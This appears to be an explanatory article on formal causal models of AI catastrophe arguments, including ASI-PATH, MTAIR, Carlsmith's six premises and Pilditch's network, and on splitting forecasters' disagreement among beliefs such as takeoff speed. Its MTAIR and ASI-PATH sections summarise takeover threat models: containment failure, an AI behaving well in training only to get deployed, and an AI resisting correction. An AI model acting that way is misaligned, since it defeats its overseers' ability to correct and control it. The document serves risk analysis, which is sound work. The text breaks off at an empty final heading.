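# Formal causal models of AI risk arguments and the problem of dividing disagreement among its causes

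## Takeoff speed, cruxes and Bayesian networks

A formal causal model of an AI risk argument is a diagram of the steps by which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, with probabilities attached to the steps. "Catastrophe" here means something on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers have drawn several such models, including the one in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), partly to find out where people who assess the risk disagree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Their report for the RAND Corporation, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers.

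Suppose Ruth puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30% and Omar puts it at 8%. Ruth expects AI to improve explosively once it reaches human level, while Omar expects slow improvement. Several methods can calculate how much of the 22-point gap is due to this one difference in belief, but they give different answers, and some people deny that there is a correct answer.

### Takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and cruxes

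Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues compare two ways of measuring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one, which is still extremely rapid by historical standards. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, emphasized the earlier period when AI goes from hugely important but below human level to human level.

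These definitions can give different answers about the same takeoff. If an AI company made large gains in its laboratory but deployed little of the result, the period Bostrom measures could end before the economy changed much. So when two people disagree about "fast takeoff", part of their disagreement may be about what the term means. In the examples below, "fast" means less than a year from human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

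The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research to produce better AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives two reasons why this might be dangerous. The loop would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Larger jumps from one model to the next would also remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

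Analysts disagree about whether the loop has already started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that benchmark scores at Anthropic have been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real research tasks than on benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

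Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. It could range from a problem solved by the engineering that developers do anyway to one that takes decades of new science.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the conclusion under debate. Sarma and colleagues use the word for questions that drive forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Here the conclusion is the probability of catastrophe, and a question can be a crux for one of these without being a crux for the other. If two people disagree about takeoff speed, but neither would change their probability of catastrophe on learning who was right, takeoff speed is not a crux for either of them.

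### A network with three variables

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a probability table for each variable given the variables that point to it. A simple example has three yes-or-no variables: whether takeoff is fast, whether alignment is hard, and whether a catastrophe happens. One arrow runs from takeoff to catastrophe and another from alignment to catastrophe.

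No arrow points to takeoff, so its table holds a single number, which for Ruth is 80%. No arrow points to alignment either, and she gives a 50% probability that it is hard. The table for catastrophe needs four rows, one for each combination of the two variables that point to it. Each further yes-or-no variable pointing to catastrophe would double the number of rows. With ten such variables in total, Ruth would have to make 1,024 separate judgements, which is a strong practical reason to draw few arrows.

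The probability of catastrophe is the chance of each combination times the chance of catastrophe in that combination, summed over all combinations. Omar gives 25% to a fast takeoff and 20% to hard alignment. He and Ruth happen to agree on the table for catastrophe. All the numbers are invented, and the zero in the last row is there only to keep the arithmetic short.

| Takeoff | Alignment | Chance of catastrophe | Ruth: chance of this case | Ruth: product | Omar: chance of this case | Omar: product |
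|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Hard | 60% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Fast | Easy | 10% | 40% | 4% | 20% | 2% |
| Slow | Hard | 20% | 10% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Slow | Easy | 0% | 10% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Total | | | 100% | 30% | 100% | 8% |

If F stands for takeoff, H for alignment and C for catastrophe, then P(C) = Σ P(F) × P(H) × P(C | F, H). The sum runs over the four combinations of F and H, and the bar means "given". Each variable's table is one *mechanism* of the network. Ruth and Omar use the same diagram and agree on one mechanism but differ on the other two. The *gap* is the 22-point difference between their values of P(C), and a belief's *share* would be the part of the gap attributable to it.

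Ruth can multiply 80% by 50% to get 40% only because the two variables are independent in her diagram, so learning the speed of takeoff would not change her estimate of whether alignment is hard. She assumed this when she drew no arrow between them. More generally, once she knows the values of the variables that point directly to some variable, nothing further back in the diagram helps to predict it. If Ruth added a box for "AI does most AI research", with its only arrow running to takeoff, it would stop affecting her forecast of catastrophe once she knew how fast takeoff was.

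The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, but the argument for a fast takeoff is about a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw this loop in another kind of graph, whose arrows show how strongly one quantity responds to another. They calculate that progress would accelerate on its own if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, and rising. A network like Ruth's has to represent all of this as one box with a single probability.

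An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network with decisions and with outcomes that someone values. Ruth might add a box for "governments slow AI development, or don't", with an arrow to takeoff, and another box that weighs a catastrophe against the benefits lost through delay. She could then work out the average value of each option and pick the better one. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use decision boxes in this way for measures that might reduce the risk. Adding a decision box also makes explicit what a forecast assumes about that decision, which forecasters often leave unstated. Lifland and colleagues do state that their 2027 forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows development by much. If Ruth's 30% assumes the same and Omar's 8% assumes that governments step in, then some of the gap between them is about politics rather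 than how AI works.

### Interaction and dependence

Two variables *interact* when the effect of one on the outcome depends on the value of the other. Worn tyres add a little to the risk of driving on a dry road and a lot on an icy one. Variables can interact without affecting each other, as the state of the tyres has no bearing on whether the road freezes. Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty interact in the table above. A fast takeoff adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if alignment is easy (from 0% to 10%) and 40 if it is hard (from 20% to 60%).

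*Dependence* means that two variables tend to go together, regardless of how they affect the outcome. If a hotel charges fixed prices for nights and breakfasts, each breakfast adds the same amount to the bill whether a guest stays one night or seven, so there is no interaction. But guests who stay longer eat more breakfasts, so the number of nights can be used to make a fair guess at the number of breakfasts.

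In Ruth's network, takeoff and alignment interact but are independent. Adding an arrow from takeoff to alignment makes them dependent. If she thinks hard alignment is 60% likely given fast takeoff and 10% likely given slow takeoff, her overall probability of hard alignment is still 50% (80% of 60%, plus 20% of 10%), and her probability of fast takeoff is still 80%. But her probability of catastrophe rises from 30% to 32.4%, because fast takeoff and hard alignment now coincide more often. Someone who asked Ruth only for her separate probabilities of fast takeoff and hard alignment would miss this increase.

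It isn't always obvious which of the two an argument supports. Two modellers could accept Ord's point about safety research falling behind and still draw different diagrams, if they define "alignment is hard" differently. If it means that the problem is hard in itself, lack of time belongs in the table for catastrophe as an interaction, because a hard problem is worse when there is less time to solve it. If it means that developers are unlikely to solve the problem in the time they have, a fast takeoff makes alignment hard, and the point belongs on an arrow from takeoff speed to alignment difficulty.

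Two beliefs can also be dependent across a group of people without being dependent in any one person's network. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff may also tend to think alignment is hard, perhaps because they read the same authors, even if each of them treats the two questions as unrelated.

### Observing and intervening

A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Observing a variable's value gives evidence about both its causes and its effects. Intervening to set the value cuts the variable off from its usual causes, so it changes only the variable's effects. In standard notation, P(C | F) is the probability of C given that we observe F, and P(C | do(F)) is the probability of C if we intervene to set F.

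In Ruth's second network, the one with dependence, learning that takeoff will be slow lowers her probability that alignment is hard to 10%, and her probability of catastrophe to 2% (10% of 20%). Now suppose governments force takeoff to be slow. If speed itself makes alignment hard, because it leaves too little time, she should again arrive at 2%. But some fact about how intelligence works might both make takeoffs fast and make minds difficult to steer. Slowing development wouldn't change that fact, so her probability that alignment is hard would still be 50%, and her probability of catastrophe would be 10%.

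Both stories fit the same probabilities for how often fast takeoff and hard alignment occur together, but they differ by a factor of five on what a slowdown would achieve. A Bayesian network can therefore accurately record Ruth's beliefs about these probabilities and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly, unless its arrows also run from causes to effects. The listener's question is ambiguous in the same way, because giving Omar Ruth's belief about takeoff might or might not mean letting his belief about alignment change with it.

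### Three meanings of "disagreement"

So far "disagreement" has meant a gap between two people. It can also mean the spread of opinion among many people or, more loosely, the uncertainty of one person who finds both sides plausible. A belief can account for much of one kind of disagreement and very little of another.

The spread, usually measured by the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), depends on who is in the group. With only Ruth and Omar present, the mean is 19% and each is 11 points away from it, so the variance is 121. If nine more people join who share all of Omar's views, the mean falls to 10% and the variance to 40, even though Ruth and Omar have not changed their beliefs and are still 22 points apart.

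Whether a question is a crux for someone depends only on that person's own beliefs, so two people can share a crux that explains none of their disagreement. In her original network, Ruth's probability of catastrophe would go to 35% if she learned that takeoff will be fast and to 10% if she learned that it will be slow. Her current 30% is the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If Omar shared her 80% for a fast takeoff and differed from her only about alignment, his probability of catastrophe would be 16.8%. Takeoff speed could not account for any of the 13.2-point gap between them, because they would agree about it. Yet learning the answer would also change his probability a lot, to 20% if takeoff is fast and 4% if it is slow.

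## Mapping AI risk arguments as diagrams, from ASI-PATH to MTAIR

Ruth and Omar can find where they disagree by comparing two numbers, because their network has only three variables. Published arguments about AI catastrophe have many more steps, some of them unstated. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) observed that people had written a lot arguing for AI risk but less explaining why someone might favour one argument over another. They drew the main hypotheses as a diagram so that researchers could find the ones they disagreed about. The MTAIR team built on this diagram and asked readers to report where the new version didn't capture their views.

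*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (Manheim, 2021) also argues for writing the arguments down formally, because anyone who makes a decision about AI risk already relies on some probabilities, and stating them lets others see the assumptions behind the decision. Writing the arguments down may also show what kind of disagreement two people have. If one gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and the other is 90% confident that it won't arrive before 2050, they can put different numbers into the same diagram. If one thinks that AI will turn out aligned by default and the other thinks that almost no possible AI is aligned, they may need different diagrams.

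### ASI-PATH

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* presents ASI-PATH, a diagram of one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI improves itself until it can take control of the world. Most of the diagram is a fault tree, a tool that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident stands at the top, with the events that could combine to cause it below. Under an AND gate all of the events have to happen, and under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum put six conditions under the catastrophe, all of which have to hold:

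- AI can in principle improve itself to the point of superintelligence.
- Someone builds a "seed AI" that is able to start this process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, which means enough power to dominate the world completely.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't adopt safe goals of its own accord.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

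If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the probability of catastrophe would be 26%. At 50% each, it would be 1.6%. But the conditions are not independent, partly because takeoff speed affects more than one of them. Barrett and Baum's diagram places takeoff under containment and distinguishes a "hard" takeoff, which is too fast for humans to intervene, from a "soft" one, which leaves them time. Takeoff speed also matters for the AI's goals, because some researchers hope to train an AI towards safe goals while it improves, which can only work if takeoff is soft. Someone who became convinced that takeoff will be hard should therefore raise their probability that containment fails and that attempts to make the goals safe fail.

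The date when the seed AI is built also affects both, but in opposite directions. An early seed AI would run on weaker hardware, so it might take off more slowly and be easier to contain. But it would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

Formal notation can expose ambiguities that are easy to miss in prose. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, and in the next sentence they join much the same conditions with "and". Either kind of containment alone would stop the AI from dominating the world, so "and" seems right. If each kind had an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability of containment failing would be 25% with "and" and 75% with "or".

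Elsewhere in the diagram, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave a gate uncertain. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including goals that stay stable as the AI improves and openness to correction during takeoff. If any one kind is sufficient, safety fails only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, safety fails when any one does. If each kind has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability that safety fails is 6% in the first case and 94% in the second. Since nobody knows which case is right, they label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability.

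They gave no probabilities, because estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. The model would also need many estimates. The influence-diagram part of ASI-PATH has decision boxes for measures such as review boards for risky research. The box for encouraging safety research alone has 30 links to the fault tree, one for each way attempts to make the AI's goals safe could fail. They thought the diagram could still help people communicate and show which early events to watch for, even without probabilities.

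### Cottier and Shah's map of hypotheses

ASI-PATH follows one story about self-improving AI, but Cottier and Shah wanted to include people who reject it. Their diagram links yes-or-no questions to the scenarios and research approaches that each answer supports. One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. They define AGI as AI that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. People who answer no to this question may expect many specialised AI services instead. Readers can also defer answering, for example because they find the concept of an agent too unclear.

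The diagram divides takeoff into two main questions: whether AI capabilities will jump on the way to AGI, and whether they will jump after it. A jump before AGI would most likely come from a new algorithm or a large increase in resources, and a jump afterwards from self-improvement. Either would reduce the opportunity to correct mistakes, so researchers who plan to make AI safe by trial and error are assuming that neither will happen. Those who expect a jump have more reason to want something close to a proof of safety in advance.

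The arrows stand for evidence rather than strict logical implication, and Cottier and Shah did not try to include every relevant one. When a reader asked about one arrow in the comments on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, the reply was that the original reason for it was no longer certain. Another reader, who had started to rebuild the diagram in software for belief networks, noticed that some arrows seemed to be missing, such as one from AI services to the ability to correct course, which better tools ought to improve. A third pointed out that the diagram left out the misuse of AI, the date of AGI, and whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

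Anyone who tried to finish converting Cottier and Shah's diagram into a Bayesian network would have trouble with its missing arrows. In a Bayesian network, leaving out an arrow is a claim about independence, as it was when Ruth drew none between takeoff and alignment. Cottier and Shah may have left out some arrows only to keep the diagram readable, so adding numbers to it could turn layout choices into claims about AI.

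### The modules of MTAIR

In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, Manheim (2021) describes the project as an attempt to map the cruxes in debates about AI catastrophe, then turn the map into software that can take in probabilities. The project started with funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and Cottier was on the team. The team published eight posts in 2021 and a summary report in 2022. The project's central term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do.

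The MTAIR model has six main parts. One covers analogies and prior beliefs. It uses evidence from human evolution, past economic transitions and recent progress in machine learning to estimate how hard it is to improve intelligence around the human level, and whether there is a ceiling not far above that level. Another covers paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and estimates when it will arrive and by what method, such as scaled-up machine learning or a computer emulation of a whole human brain. Both supply inputs to the modules on takeoff.

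The module on learned optimisation covers the possibility that training produces an AI with goals other than the ones its developers trained it for. Humans are a similar case, because natural selection favoured those who reproduced, but they often pursue pleasure even when it doesn't lead to children. An AI with different goals might behave well in training only so that its developers deploy it. The part on safety research covers whether various research programmes will succeed and how their success would help. Developers might align high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ahead of time or correct its behaviour as they go.

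The last part contains two groups of failure modes. In the first, an HLMI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it disastrously. In the second, nobody gains such an advantage, but humans gradually or suddenly lose control to many AI systems, or competition between the systems' owners destroys most of what people value. MTAIR stops at these points of no return and does not model the catastrophe in detail.

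In the diagrams, an oval or rounded box can represent a hypothesis, a crux or another quantity of interest, and a bold outline marks a module that contains more boxes. Cruxes have no separate symbol, which is reasonable because the same box can be a crux for one person but not for another.

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models, and planned to calculate probabilities by Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a value for each uncertain variable, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. With Ruth's original network, about 3,000 out of 10,000 runs would end in catastrophe. The team planned to use expert estimates, which users could replace with their own.

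An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one variable affects the estimate of another, whether or not one causes the other. Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, draw an arrow from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date suggests that few remain. In reality, the number of breakthroughs presumably affects the date, so the arrow runs from effect to cause. This matters for any method that uses the arrows to divide credit.

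### What determines takeoff in MTAIR

Ruth's network has a single box for takeoff. MTAIR has four separate outputs:

- *Intelligence explosion*: whether AI that improves AI will eventually make capabilities grow almost vertically over a large range.
- *Discontinuity*: whether capabilities will jump around the time of HLMI for some reason other than self-improvement.
- *Takeoff speed*: how fast the world economy will grow once HLMI is a mature technology.
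- *Distribution*: whether there will be many comparably powerful AI systems or only a few.

To show how these can vary, Martin and Eth summarise the public views of Christiano, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, and add an imaginary sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity | Yes | No | No | No |
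| Economic growth after HLMI | Accelerating, with no significant doublings along the way | Accelerating, with complete doublings of about a year along the way | Doubles every few weeks to months | Doubles every few years or more slowly |
| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano often take opposite sides on fast takeoff, yet both expect an intelligence explosion. Hanson doesn't expect one, but he expects far faster growth than the sceptic does. Anyone who wants to say how much of a gap is due to takeoff must therefore first decide which of these boxes count as takeoff.

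The model has two routes to an intelligence explosion. The software route has three conditions: improvements don't become much harder as AI gets smarter, there is no ceiling just above human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. On the hardware route, HLMIs design and produce better hardware, so more HLMIs can run and work on hardware. This could happen even if no individual AI became much smarter.

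Whether there is a discontinuity depends partly on the last missing ingredient of HLMI. If it is hardware, a discontinuity would require AI capabilities to jump with the last increase in computing power. If it is software, the last step might be like a missing gear, without which the rest doesn't work. For example, a brain emulation that was 99% complete would probably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. If there is no missing gear, the number of remaining breakthroughs matters, since each contributes more when there are fewer. "Few" here means at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and at most nine smaller breakthroughs.

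Martin and Eth assume that economic growth accelerates if there is an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, they assume the economy moves to a new steady growth rate, which they estimate mainly from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Those precedents alone would suggest an economy that doubles every few days or weeks. They adjust this estimate for how hard they expect further improvements in intelligence to be.

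Distribution depends partly on the other three outputs. A discontinuity would probably leave one project far ahead of the others. Fast growth would make it harder for rivals to catch up by imitation and give the leading projects more reason to use their discoveries themselves and keep them secret.

### From takeoff to catastrophe

Takeoff affects the risk of catastrophe in MTAIR by at least four routes. In the most familiar one, faster progress leaves less time to notice that an HLMI is misbehaving and correct it, so HLMI is more likely to end up misaligned. This route matters less if developers have aligned the HLMI ahead of time, since there is less to correct.

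Another route runs from economic growth to a decisive strategic advantage, because fast growth widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals. MTAIR includes a calculation of how long a project would take to exceed half of the world economy just by growing. If a project starts at 1% of the world economy and the rest of the world stands still, it needs about 6.6 doublings to match the other 99%. This takes less than seven months if the project doubles every month, and more than six years if it doubles every year. A one-year lead would be enough to outgrow the rest of the world with monthly doubling, but not with yearly doubling. The team treats owning half of the economy as an upper limit on the advantage needed, since people have taken over countries by political manipulation without first owning that much.

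Takeoff also affects decisive strategic advantage by influencing how HLMI is distributed. A project with the only HLMI may be able to take over before it has any competitors. If there are many comparable HLMIs, one of them has to overpower the others or several have to form a coalition.

In the remaining route, faster growth makes society more likely to become so dependent on AI systems that it can no longer switch them off. This contributes to scenarios in which humans lose control without any single project taking over.

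Some of these routes raise the risk and others lower it. In MTAIR, a loss of control counts only if nobody has gained a decisive strategic advantage, and a fast takeoff makes such an advantage more likely. Suppose a fast takeoff raised the chance of a takeover from 5% to 20% and lowered the chance of a loss of control from 15% to 5%. The total chance of catastrophe would rise only from 20% to 25%, even though the likelier kind of catastrophe would change from a loss of control to a takeover.

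### Beliefs that affect both takeoff and alignment

In Ruth's network nothing points to takeoff, so one can change her belief about it without changing anything else. In MTAIR many of the beliefs that determine takeoff also affect other things. Someone who decides that intelligence is easy to improve around the human level should expect fewer remaining breakthroughs, faster growth, and larger gains for projects that buy more hardware. This one change affects discontinuity, takeoff speed and distribution.

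The type of HLMI has even wider effects. It influences whether there is a missing gear, how many breakthroughs remain, how much it costs to enter the race, and how easily AI systems can share what they have learned. It also matters for alignment, because early HLMIs that emulate or imitate humans might be better at making progress on safety.

Suppose a third forecaster, Nadia, shares Ruth's table for catastrophe. If the first HLMI is a brain emulation, Nadia gives a 90% probability to fast takeoff and 20% to hard alignment. If it is anything else, she gives 50% to fast takeoff and 60% to hard alignment. If she treats takeoff speed and alignment difficulty as independent given the type of HLMI, her probability of catastrophe is 18% with emulation and 26% without it. Evidence for emulation would therefore raise her probability of a fast takeoff and lower her probability of catastrophe.

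An analyst who didn't know Nadia's reasons might start from her figures for AI that isn't an emulation, raise only the probability of fast takeoff to 90%, and get 37%. But this combines her belief about takeoff for emulations with her belief about alignment for other AI, so it doesn't match her view of either.

Alignment can also influence takeoff. Martin and Eth suggest that an HLMI that resists correction may be more likely to eliminate rival projects, which would leave fewer systems. So the two beliefs that Ruth and Omar treat as separate are connected in MTAIR before anyone adds numbers.

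### Missing probabilities and other limits

By the last of the 2021 posts, the team had not yet tried its elicitation methods on outside experts. Manheim explains that asking for probabilities would have been premature, because experts might not mean the same thing by terms such as HLMI. The team instead tested pile sorting on its own members. Participants group cards labelled with AI safety terms and explain their choices as an interviewer questions them. Comparing the groupings might show where experts think about the subject differently, though the team had not found a good way to summarise the results.

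Without experts' probabilities, MTAIR can show which beliefs might account for a disagreement between two people, but not how much each belief contributes. Manheim was unsure how useful these probabilities would be and thought the diagram might be the more valuable part of the project. The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the possibility that long-term forecasts are unreliable or that the diagram itself is wrong, and to reduce confidence in the model's conclusions accordingly.

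Some of the limits the team acknowledges concern takeoff. The team's model mostly treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity. Martin and Eth give the example of a language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9%. This might look like steady progress, but the better model might be able to run companies when the earlier one could only write news articles. Whether that counts as a discontinuity depends on which quantity one measures. They also say that the team's model needs more detail on physical bottlenecks, which seem to be a major point of disagreement, and on how regulation and slow politics might hold back growth.

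The part on failure modes also makes simplifying assumptions. Most of its outcomes are all-or-nothing, humanity never recovers from a temporary loss of control, and aligned and misaligned HLMIs never exist at the same time. Someone who thinks that aligned AI systems will help restrain misaligned ones therefore couldn't represent one of their main reasons for optimism in the model.

The work was also slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes software that extracts such models from text, and its preface calls MTAIR's approach "arduously manual". Some of the MTAIR team later used Analytica to model a much shorter argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for which numerical estimates already existed.

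## Putting numbers on the arguments

Carlsmith wrote his argument in 2021 for Open Philanthropy. It concerns APS systems, his term for AI systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or scientific research. It also makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He splits the question into six premises and gives each one a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

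| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion in total) | 65% | 13.5% |
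| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so Carlsmith can multiply them without assuming that the premises are independent. But at each step he has to consider what the world would probably be like if the earlier premises were true.

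Takeoff speed is not one of the six premises, but a fast takeoff would make premises 3, 4 and 5 more likely, because it leaves less time to solve alignment and correct mistakes.

Suppose that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. Suppose also that Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 is the average of 80% if takeoff is fast and 50% if it is slow, and that his 40% for premise 5 is the average of 60% if it is fast and 20% if it is slow. If the other premises stay the same, the risk is 9.5% with a fast takeoff and 2.0% with a slow one. These average to 5.7% rather than 5.1%, because the damage in premise 4 would be evidence that takeoff was fast. Someone who took this into account would give premise 5 a probability of about 45%. If two people disagreed only about takeoff speed, their answers to Carlsmith's questions would make them appear to disagree about premises 4 and 5.

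Other hidden variables cause similar problems. Participants in a 2023 workshop on the argument pointed out that premise 3 could be true even if some careful developers had built aligned APS systems, which might then help with defence. Anyone estimating the probability of premise 4 therefore has to average over worlds with aligned defenders, worlds where earlier accidents led to a strong response, and worlds where a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to respond.

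### The 2023 Analytica model

In 2023 some of the MTAIR team turned the six premises into an Analytica model that anyone could run in a web browser. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' median risk is 9.15%, but their figures vary enormously. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's decomposition. They might still have a probability of catastrophe in mind, but they have no set of six probabilities to compare with anyone else's.

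The team also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers to each question. They converted each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fitted a bell curve to the log-odds, and converted back, which keeps every value between 0% and 100%. The program then combines the six distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. The result implies about a 10% chance that an expert would put the risk above 17%, and a 5% chance that they would put it above 27%.

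The fitted curves roughly show where the reviewers disagree. Nearly all of the reviewers think premise 6 is close to certain, while their answers on premise 1 are spread almost evenly across the range. However, fitting a separate curve to each question discards the information about who gave which answers. If the reviewers most worried about alignment were also the most worried about takeover, the curves wouldn't show it.

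The model also lets users weigh Carlsmith's argument against an "outside view", meaning considerations that don't depend on the details of the argument. One is that humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, which suggests that AI might displace humans. Others suggest that the risk is lower, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe and people's tendency to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster they see coming.

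Suppose a user gets 5% from the six premises and 1% from the outside view. A weighted average that gives the premises three times as much weight as the outside view is 4%. With equal weights, which the workshop participants recommended, it is 3%. So two people could agree on all six premises and still disagree about the risk. Something like this may have happened when superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, discussed AI risk with specialists. The two groups agreed on many predictions about AI but continued to disagree about the risk, apparently because the superforecasters generally distrusted this kind of argument.

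### Why uncertainty lowers the median but not the mean

Froolow, a pseudonymous analyst who builds models in health economics, had earlier added uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's six probabilities and concluded that the risk was lower than Carlsmith thought. In the Analytica model, the median risk likewise falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the uncertainty about each premise grows. This seems odd, because being less sure of the premises does not in itself make people safer.

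If two premises each have a probability of 50%, the product of their probabilities is 25%. Suppose instead that someone thinks the right probability for each premise is either 10% or 90%, but has no idea which. The four equally likely combinations give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median has fallen to 9%, but the mean is still 25%. Someone who can't tell which of the four is right should use the mean and act as if the risk were 25%.

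The effect reverses if the two premises are instead things that must both go right for humanity to survive. The same uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival from 25% to 9%, which raises the median risk from 75% to 91%, while the mean risk stays at 75%. The MTAIR team concluded that the apparent change in risk was an illusion. The mean did fall very slightly in their model, but only because they had held each premise's median fixed instead of its mean.

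This relies on the uncertainties about the two premises being unrelated. In general, for two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y).

E stands for the mean. The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. It is zero in the example above. If a common cause makes both probabilities 10% or both 90%, the product is either 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41% and a covariance of 0.16. If one probability is 90% whenever the other is 10%, the product is always 9% and the covariance is −0.16. So the same beliefs about each premise on its own could justify a risk of 9%, 25% or 41%, depending on how the premises are related.

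The MTAIR team acknowledged that the covariances are probably not zero and that their model doesn't represent them. Takeoff speed is one likely source. In the earlier example, it produced a covariance of 0.03 between premises 4 and 5, which raised the risk from 5.1% to 5.7%. The Analytica model can therefore show which premises reviewers disagree about, but not how much of their disagreement on different premises has the same cause.

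### Pilditch's network

Toby Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inferences, argued that a single chain of probabilities hides how one fact can affect several steps. He built a Bayesian network with 11 yes-or-no variables, arranged partly like the case against a murder suspect. To cause a catastrophe, an AI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (a way around human control) and the means (enough power). Someone must also build it, and people are more likely to build and deploy it if they have an incentive.

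The motive, the opportunity and the means all require a workable design for AGI, which Pilditch gives a 65% probability by 2070. He gives misaligned goals and escape from control an overall probability of 44% each. Multiplying these as if they were independent would give a 20% probability of both happening. In his network the probability is 31%, almost entirely because neither can happen without a workable design. Carlsmith's chain avoids this particular mistake because his later premises already assume that someone can build the AI.

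Pilditch also adds a dependence that isn't in Carlsmith's chain. Carlsmith estimates the incentives to build APS systems before he considers whether they are dangerous. In Pilditch's network, the danger affects the incentives. If developers can't see an AI's dangerous features, the probability of an incentive to build and deploy it is 80%. If they can see that it has misaligned goals and that they can't control it, the probability falls to 1%. He thinks there is a 50% chance that developers won't be able to see such features in 2070.

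With Pilditch's central figures, the risk by 2070 would be about 2.9% if the incentive were always 80% likely, but including this link lowers it to 1.6%. He calls the figures for incentives speculative, so this reduction of nearly half depends on numbers he has little evidence for. His full simulation, which also varies the inputs, gives a risk of 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100.

Better handling of dependence explains only part of the difference from Carlsmith's 5%. Pilditch requires both a workable design and affordable hardware, gives each a probability of 65%, and treats them as independent, which makes their joint probability 42%. But Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 already covers whether APS systems are both possible and affordable, so Pilditch seems to have counted much the same obstacle twice.

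Anyone who disagrees with Pilditch can change a table in his network and see how the risk changes. But the network has no variable for takeoff speed. Someone who expected a fast takeoff would have to decide how it affects control, power and the visibility of danger, and change the table for each by hand.

### Froolow's race

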